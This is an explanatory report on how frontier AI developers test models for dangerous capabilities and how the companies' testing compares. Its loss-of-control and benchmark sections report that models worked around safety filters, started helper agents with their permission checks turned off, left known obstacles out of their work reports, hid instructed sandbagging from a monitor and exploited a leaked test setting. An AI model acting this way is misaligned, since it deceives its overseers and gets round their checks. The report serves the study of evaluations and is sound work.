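# Do frontier AI developers test seriously for dangerous capabilities, and how is their testing graded?

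## What dangerous-capability testing is and what would make it substantive

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. Frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the current highest level of capability, run these tests on new models, usually before release. They report some of the results in a document published with the model, called a system card or model card. For people outside the company, this document is often the main evidence of what a new model could do if misused. But a company can truthfully write that it tested for dangerous capabilities whether it spent an afternoon on multiple-choice questions or months on laboratory trials, so that statement alone does not show that the testing was serious.

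Five risk areas recur in the companies' plans. For biological and chemical weapons, a model could guide a person through steps that now take an expert. In cyberattack, a model might find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems, or let one attacker do the work of many. Automated AI research is a less direct danger. A model that could replace a company's own researchers might speed up progress so much that the other dangers arrived before anyone had prepared for them. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a system. Manipulation means deliberately distorting what large populations or powerful individuals believe. The most extreme risk is existential, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

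Companies and regulators categorize the risks differently. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that studies and tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose AI, lists weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation as risks, and treats automated AI research as one route to loss of control.

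### From threat model to decision

A test result means little without the reasoning on either side of it. Take an invented model, Heron, with invented numbers.

Heron's developer starts with a threat model, which is a stated account of who could use Heron to cause which harm, and by what steps. It imagines someone with an undergraduate degree in biology who wants to produce a known pathogen. The biologists it consults think this person would most likely fail in the lab, when experiments go wrong for reasons a beginner can't diagnose, so the developer should test whether Heron can help with troubleshooting. According to METR, Google DeepMind sets its thresholds in a similar way, by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then asking what minimal set of capabilities a model would need to make them possible.

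The developer then chooses a test. The most direct would be a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a harm-relevant task with and without the model's help. That would take months, so the developer begins with 200 written questions about failed experiments, on which specialists average 40%. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a similar compromise at OpenAI, which pairs frequent automated tests with slower, expert-led "deep dives" that check them.

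Before testing Heron, its developer writes down that it will treat a quiz score of 40% or more as a sign that the model may have reached its capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards or take some other decision. The threshold concerns what the model can do in the real world, and the quiz score is only a proxy for that. For example, no quiz directly measures whether a model has reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns whether the model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

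Heron scores 22% on the first run, partly because it refuses many of the questions. That is comfortably below the line, and a careless company would report it and stop. Careful testing continues with elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, extra computing time or further training. The testers switch to a helpful-only model, a version the company has trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. They also give it a search tool, rewrite the prompts and allow it more time on each question. With these changes, the score rises to 47%.

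Real cases have shown much larger jumps. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and procedures through which it works. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A test therefore establishes only a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities this way, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes the lower bound less dependable still, since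 the model might deliberately do badly.

Heron's 47% is above the threshold. Answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory, so the result doesn't show that Heron would enable an attack, but the developer can no longer rule that out. It might now pay for the uplift trial, withhold Heron, or assume the worst and add safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, and they include refusals, filters, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights, the stored numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Some of these choices cannot wait until the release date, because staff may already be using the model, a practice known as internal deployment.

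OpenAI publicly went through a similar sequence in August 2026 with a model named Astra. Its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability covers, among other things, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. After early evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it paused internal activities involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After further tests, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

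### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies began to put this reasoning into writing in 2023. METR proposed the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and responds to severe risks from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its core, as Anthropic (2026) later explained, was a set of if-then commitments under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Such commitments are appealing because a company can make them without predicting when a danger will arrive. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Google DeepMind had its own framework by the following May.

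On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit held in Seoul by the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gives the terms. Each company that had not already done so would publish a safety framework describing how it would measure its models' risks and at what point severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the most extreme circumstances, if mitigations could not keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries had also agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment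 to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The promises were voluntary, although lawmakers in California, the EU and elsewhere have since made some of them compulsory. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) noted that only three of the 16 signatories had detailed policies beforehand. By December 2025, according to METR, four more companies had joined the commitments and twelve companies had published policies. Nine of those policies included capability thresholds, but only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. Its omission from the other five is striking, given the gains GPT-4 Turbo made with better scaffolding.

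### Five marks of substantive testing

A developer can have a written framework and still test only superficially under it. No regulator or company has issued an agreed list of what makes testing substantive. The five marks below are an unofficial synthesis of the steps in Heron's story and the demands of regulators and critics.

1. The tests cover the main risks.
2. The testers draw out the model's full ability.
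3. The company fixes a threshold before it sees the results.
4. A bad result can change a decision.
5. Outsiders can check the work.

Coverage is the easiest to judge from outside a company. In December 2025, for instance, METR listed only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons as the threats in Meta's framework, with nothing on loss of control. It is harder to know whether coverage is complete, because testers look for the dangers they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that no human had considered.

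How much elicitation is enough depends on which threat the company is testing for. The European Commission's code asks signatories to match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve, and to give the model the tools it would have in ordinary use. A competent team can probably match amateurs, but matching a state's specialists is much harder, not least because the extent of their skill is secret. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the standard fails for a model that pursues aims of its own, since the model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. If they are right, good elicitation supports fairly strong conclusions about misuse but only weak ones about loss of control.

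Thresholds should be fixed before testing because a company that sets them after seeing the results can call any result acceptable. This has proved difficult in practice. After two and a half years with its policy, Anthropic reported that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, in part because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

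Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer specifies in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control. For automated AI research, it keeps something closer to a measurable threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling here means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, the doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Dropping the detailed specifications elsewhere is understandable, since a precise threshold is of little use when no available test can show whether a model has passed it. But a company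 that writes its argument after seeing the results can shape the argument to fit them, which it could not do with a numerical threshold recorded beforehand.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether test results can change a company's decisions, because a company that gets a reassuring result will release the model whether or not it would have heeded a worrying one. Written rules provide some evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risk. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because those leaders also have a product to launch, how they respond to worrying results is better evidence than the written rule.

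Outside checking also ranges from weak, where a reader can follow the method in a system card, to strong, where an external evaluator tests the model or reviews the company's own tests. The European Commission's code leans towards the strong end. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks, and companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. A company is exempt from using independent evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator.

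The same code defines rigour in three parts. Internal validity means a result is as accurate as possible within the test setting, with a large enough sample, repeated runs, and no questions leaked into the model's training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Heron's quiz could have strong internal validity and reproducibility but weak external validity, because it doesn't test anyone in a laboratory. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote all three, many of them from older fields such as psychology and economics.

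The two lists partly overlap. Reproducibility is close to outside checking, and poor elicitation damages both kinds of validity. But a test could meet all three of the code's standards without affecting anything the company does, because the code deals with thresholds and decisions in separate provisions. The five marks don't cover sample sizes or leaked questions, so a company could show all five and still get its statistics wrong. However, a reader can look for most of the marks in published documents, whereas judging internal validity usually takes data that companies don't release.

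### Practice, disclosure and commitment

Most judgements of these companies also begin with published documents. This is a problem because a company's practice (what it does), disclosure (what it reports having done) and commitment (what it promises to do) are separate, and any one can exist without the others.

For example, Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and so promised to publish a safety framework. Two years later it had not published one, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a scorecard, or published rating of several companies against common criteria, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Z.ai's actual practice is less clear. The index credits it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and some protection against threats from internal deployment,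 so the lack of a framework does not mean that the company does nothing about safety. But that is no reason to assume that it tests thoroughly without disclosing it.

A developer can also weaken its commitment to pause development while promising to disclose more, as Anthropic did in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the pause commitment in earlier versions of the company's policy. In the revised version, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It also committed to publishing detailed risk reports every three to six months. Neither change establishes how well Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities.

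The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. In 2025 it found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. This widely repeated finding covers only what companies reported, so the other four may have done such testing without disclosing it.

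## What the leading companies report testing

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all publicly describe their tests for dangerous capabilities, the results, and the decisions they made based on them. The table shows the position in June 2026, as the Future of Life Institute compiled it for its AI Safety Index from the companies' documents on four models. OpenAI uses two levels, High and the more serious Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and sets an "alert threshold" below each as an early warning. Meta rates the risk a model would pose without safeguards, then the risk with them in place.

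| Risk area | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Uncertain for known weapons; below the threshold for novel ones | High, below Critical | Below alert threshold | High without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| Cyberattack | No formal threshold; similar to Opus 4.6 | High, below Critical | Above alert threshold, below critical level | Moderate |
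| Automated AI research | Below threshold | Below High | Below alert threshold | Rated under loss of control |
| Loss of control | Very low risk | No formal level | Below alert threshold | Moderate or lower |
| Manipulation | Tested, with no formal threshold | No tests reported | Below alert threshold | No separate rating |

Three of the companies each released the version of its model that it had tested in the final round. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round, but described the changes. It also referred readers to its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for much of the testing method.

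Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported on stronger models, and some of the ratings have gone up. OpenAI paused some internal work in August because of GPT-6 Astra, then released the model on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark are older than these models, so some of the difference between the companies' results is due to the models' ages.

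### Biological and chemical weapons

Like the quiz for the invented model Heron, the companies' biology tests concentrate on troubleshooting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used a set of questions written by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with a picture, and lists several statements about it. A model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so blind guessing rarely works.

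OpenAI combines them with three other sets and gives the scores in detail in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For each set, OpenAI used a level of expert performance as an "indicative threshold". In virology, for instance, 36 specialists had averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of a specialist who does better than four-fifths of the others.

| Test | Contents | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
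|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions from SecureBio | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions about errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 unpublished questions on practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on procedures that scientists had used themselves | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

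The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions. This gives an upper bound on what Astra knows. On the tacit-knowledge set, whether Astra reaches 80% depends on how refusals are counted. The two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60, so Astra would have had to get at least ten of those 16 right. Testing a helpful-only version could have shown whether it would, and OpenAI did use one for its harder biology tests.

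Astra passed three of the four thresholds with refusals counted this way. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests are now too easy to be informative and is considering retiring them. OpenAI rated Astra High as a precaution, but accepts that laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion.

For biology, OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI tests for this indirectly, with prediction problems taken from biological research. In one, the model sees measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus shell and must predict how well another 1,100 will assemble. OpenAI scores the predictions by how closely their ranking matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. A simple baseline built on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and the threshold is 0.600. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same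 as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored below the thresholds on three new tests that use unpublished experiments. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds for these tests, and says they were difficult to set.

One of the older tests that OpenAI retired shows how a score can mislead. The model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model discovered this from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true". With that clue, a model has a one-in-five chance of solving an otherwise hard problem by guessing.

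Written questions are also a poor measure of how much a model would help over a long project. Companies therefore ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, which is called expert red-teaming. Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 to nine experts in biology and two in chemistry. They found it good at combining published research, but weak when a plan needed a new approach and overconfident about whether particular steps would work. Google DeepMind's experts work through an attack scenario stage by stage and compare the model's help with what they can find on the web.

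For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had two pandemic scientists test a version without biological safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts like those an adversary with no specialist knowledge might write. They judged the model weak at inventing biological threats, according to system card passages quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also commissioned a simulated laboratory in which the model had to plan and carry out weeks of work on harmless organisms without guidance. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on that test would be worrying. Outside testing, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes in biological ability and no sudden jump.

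The companies ran similar kinds of tests but reached different decisions. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Opus 4.7 could help someone produce a known weapon, so it required safeguards at least as strong as those it already used. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to an attack. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and usable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages were not novel or complete enough to significantly help an attacker with modest resources. It therefore placed the model below even the alert threshold.

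These decisions could all be right, since the models and thresholds differ. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta treated uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards, whereas Google DeepMind seems to have wanted clearer evidence of danger before counting a threshold as crossed. The Future of Life Institute lists tests on helpful-only or reduced-refusal versions for the other three companies but none for Google DeepMind. If Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some of the questions, its results may understate its capabilities.

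### Cyberattack

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a computer can check whether an attack worked. For years the standard test was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a small, deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the 35 challenges that Anthropic chose from Cybench, a public collection, when scored on a single attempt. At that point the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. GPT-5.5 had also saturated OpenAI's own challenges. Before assessing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired those challenges and CVE-Bench, a set of tasks based on publicly catalogued flaws.

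Scores also depend on how many attempts the testers allow. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all 12 attempts is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so its pass@12 is about 46%. The 46% figure is a better guide to danger than the 5% figure when an attacker can retry easily and tell at once whether an attempt has worked. That is often true of hacking, but a failed laboratory experiment may waste weeks.

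OpenAI reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, for GPT-5.5 on its capture-the-flag challenges, based on 16 runs of each. By the usual method, a single success in 16 runs gives a challenge a score of 75%, because 12 runs picked at random have a 12 in 16 chance of including it. Meta reported Cybench results for between one and 30 attempts. Comparing companies' scores therefore requires checking the number of attempts behind each one.

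Extra attempts usually help less than the 5% example suggests, because some tasks are much harder than others. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the site of the Italian technology company noze, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt. If every task had been equally hard, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts. OpenAI measured 68.7%, so Sol was mostly solving the same easier tasks again. Astra went from 88.0% on one attempt to 99.2% within four, so this new benchmark is also close to saturation.

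As the old puzzles became too easy, the companies turned to flaws in real software. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could turn crashes in the Firefox browser into control of the program, and gave half marks for partial control. The model gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but much less often than Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Anthropic had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, so its scores may understate the abilities an attacker could restore by training it further.

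Tests that use known flaws can overstate a model's skill, because the model may have read about those flaws. ExploitBench uses 41 past flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI doubts that this reflects skill alone. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze. The two versions may not use exactly the same scoring, so the whole drop from 100% cannot be attributed to memory. While taking the newer test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have remembered.

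Google DeepMind organises its tests around the stages of a cyberattack. Its first set has 50 challenges in reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection, and a newer set tests complete attacks that combine these stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold, but after further testing the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level. The model did significantly worse in Deep Think mode than in its ordinary mode, so testers can't assume that the setting with the most reasoning time will show the most ability. Meta also ran hacking challenges on Muse Spark and concluded that the model would not materially change the threat from network break-ins, mass exploitation of critical flaws or fraud.

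OpenAI based its Critical rating for Astra partly on work that no benchmark captures. Its experts told the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The experts could step in for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it broke out of the browser's protections, although the experts later found that this build lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to gain privileges it should not have had.

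These feats were far beyond GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had rated below Critical because it could not produce a complete attack on a hardened real-world target. It is less clear whether they met the definition of Critical. A model can meet it either by finding unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems or by devising new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The experts' account covers flaws in two systems, and Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI published no numerical cut-off for its cyber benchmarks, but said that, based on all the evidence, it believed Astra had reached Critical. It still released the model, but said that only a group of testers would at first have access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

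Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, but a model's cyber ability affects how the company releases it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners.

### Automated AI research

Companies have to use smaller tasks, or what they see happening around them, to infer how much a model speeds up AI research, because nobody can run a year of that research twice, with and without the model's help.

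OpenAI draws many of its tasks from its own researchers' work. It gave GPT-6 Astra 41 bugs from real experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 78% of them, equivalent to 32 bugs, and this was still below the indicative threshold for High. In another test, the model has one powerful chip and tries to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set standard:

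score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would cut an hour of training to under 17 minutes. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI points out that tuning a small training run is very different from designing and managing a frontier one.

A further test gives the model five hours to improve an open-source base model, one that has not yet had the later training that makes it follow instructions. OpenAI measures how far the attempt closes the gap with a version that has had this training:

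score = (new result − base result) ÷ (instruction-trained result − base result)

For example, if the base model gets 20 on an exam, the instruction-trained version gets 60 and the attempt gets 50, the score is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. An AI judge gives zero to any attempt that cheats, for instance by training on the exam's answers.

OpenAI's ratings for AI self-improvement rose quickly. The company saw no plausible chance that GPT-5.5 would reach High, and GPT-6 Astra was still below that level in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first publicly released OpenAI model to be rated High in this category, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review that quotes the card. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach High.

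Google DeepMind relies on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. The company leaves out two tasks that need internet access and compares the model's solutions with human ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor but stayed below the alert threshold on average. Google DeepMind reasons that a model that does poorly on such narrow tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully. This is plausible, but a high score would be much harder to interpret, because real research also involves choosing problems and keeping a project going for months. Meta judged Muse Spark too limited for the long, creative work that could speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it.

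Anthropic also gave Opus 4.7 research tasks, such as training a language model and writing fast low-level code. To decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic looked at whether its models were improving faster than before, rather than at the scores on these tasks. For this it adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the original index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164.

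Anthropic is concerned with the slope. To use invented numbers, if its models had been gaining 10 points a year and then began gaining 20, progress would have reached the doubled rate named in its policy. Anthropic found no sustained doubling at the time of Opus 4.7. More chips or more staff could also steepen the slope, so someone has to judge how much of the change is due to AI. A new slope takes several models to show up clearly, and the acceleration may be well under way by then.

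Anthropic's second reason was the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. After talking to staff and watching research progress, the officer concluded that Opus 4.7 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Staff surveys and case studies of the model's mistakes provided context. This evidence is useful because it comes from real research, but outsiders cannot repeat the observations, and the officer works for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI may be moving towards a similar approach, since Mowshowitz's review includes a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index".

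### Loss of control

To judge the risk of losing control of a model, a company needs to know whether the model could get around human oversight and whether it would tend to try. Google DeepMind mainly tests whether the model could. Its tests include four challenges in stealth (acting without being noticed) and 11 in situational awareness (working out facts about the model's own circumstances). Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at situational awareness than its predecessor, though inconsistent, and remained below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind calls this area exploratory and has not said what level of risk it would accept.

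Anthropic tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task while appearing to do an ordinary one, and it audits the model's behaviour for deception. It also examines how a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. For Opus 4.7 it considered eight routes, including sabotage of other AI developers' research and use inside major governments. It rated the overall risk very low, but by September it had raised that rating to low because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain how its models behave. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports from the September card that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters to finish a task and, in less than 0.01% of cases, started helper agents with their permission checks turned off.

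OpenAI tests whether a new model tends to misbehave by simulating how it would have handled real work. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also baits models, for example with a storage system they have no permission to attack, to see whether they will break in. GPT-6 Astra rarely did unless told to. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

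Another OpenAI experiment raises doubts about all the other results. The company told Astra to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system then checked the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of deception. When OpenAI also told the models to hide their sandbagging, this monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model chose to sandbag covertly.

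The experiment shows that Astra can do this when instructed. It doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it still makes a low score less reassuring. OpenAI kept Astra below Critical in biology because the model missed every threshold at that level. However, the company has no dependable way to tell a model that can't do a task from one that won't. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

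Meta includes this problem in its assessment of loss of control. The assessment covers whether pre-release tests and automated monitoring are still reliable, and whether the model tends to misbehave, sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. Meta rated Muse Spark's risk moderate or lower.

### Manipulation

Google DeepMind has the most developed tests for manipulation, including an experiment with human participants. People discuss a topic with the model, and researchers compare their changes in belief with those of a group given material not produced by AI. The largest effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 20% of the comparison group changed their minds, that ratio would mean about 47% of the people who talked to the model did. Google DeepMind placed the result below the alert threshold. In a separate test, it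 measures how often the model uses manipulative techniques, both with simulated users and in records of the human conversations.

Anthropic tests whether a model could run an influence campaign. It gave helpful-only versions of Opus 4.7 two scenarios, discouraging people from voting and dividing a country politically, and varied how much the simulated online platforms obstructed the campaign. The model scored higher than Opus 4.6 on both, but Anthropic concluded that the model would still need a person to direct most of the steps. There is no formal threshold for this capability, so the result could not trigger anything under Anthropic's policy.

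The index lists no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, and manipulation is not among the three categories in which OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra. Meta has no separate manipulation assessment either, although its cyber tests for Muse Spark covered fraud and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Neither approach is likely to detect a model that could shift the political views of a large population.

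### From fixed scores to judgement

OpenAI ties its results to thresholds most visibly. A reader can compare GPT-6 Astra's scores on the four troubleshooting tests with the published thresholds and see why the company rated the model High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) goes further by separating the tests used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers know which results counted. But the scores don't automatically determine the rating, because OpenAI calls its thresholds indicative and the GPT-6 Astra card has no rule for how many a model must pass. The wording is looser still for cybersecurity, where the GPT-6.2 card describes the main tests only as ones that "inform the assessment" of the Critical level.

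Google DeepMind compares results with its alert thresholds, but for biology its experts make an overall judgment. Meta compares a model's performance across a group of tests with that of similar models and asks whether it can rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. Anthropic relies least on fixed scores, since even its doubling rule depends on a judgment about what caused the rise.

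This shift towards judgement is partly a response to saturation, because a company that replaces a saturated test must also choose a new threshold with little experience to guide it. Using judgement also lets companies consider evidence that a score leaves out, such as Astra's remembered exploit or its 41 hours of work on a browser. The results have not always favoured the companies' commercial interests. OpenAI used judgement to give Astra the most serious cyber rating in its framework, which brought extra restrictions. But outsiders find a judgement harder to check than a score.

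A company can also assess a new model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied largely on this kind of comparison. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and it showed no new worrying tendencies. This approach avoids repeating months of work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. Anthropic's August risk report raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, weeks after the company had relied on the lower rating to clear Opus 5.

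## Companies that report little or no testing

xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are frontier developers too, but they publish much less about what their models could do if misused. By 3 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no reported dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. For Z.ai's GLM-5 it had found only a score on a cyber benchmark, unconnected to any assessment of risk. xAI had published some tests but nothing on automated AI research. In August, xAI and Z.ai both released stronger models and reported more about them.

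| Company | Tests reported | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (Grok 4.6) | Hacking, biology and chemistry, dishonesty, AI-research tasks | Thresholds printed beside the scores; manipulation; loss of control |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.3) | Three hacking benchmarks | Biology, safeguards, loss of control; no safety framework as of June |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen 3.5 Max) | Some results on misaligned behaviour | Dangerous-capability tests; a safety framework |
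| DeepSeek (V4) | None | Dangerous-capability tests; a safety framework |
| Mistral (Large 3) | None | Dangerous-capability tests; a safety framework |

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed what it covers from one model to the next. In its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) it reported biology, cyber and deception benchmarks but assigned the model no risk tier. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has neither, although xAI did measure how often the model lies under pressure and how often it gives in to a user who is wrong.

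xAI took some care over elicitation when it tested Grok 4.6 for hacking and biology capabilities. It ran nearly all of these capability tests without the safeguards it uses in production. It also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model. xAI says they corroborated its cyber results, but it does not name them or publish their findings. One of its two main hacking tests was CVE-Bench, which OpenAI retired before assessing GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4.6 scored 39.8%, so the test was not yet saturated for xAI's model.

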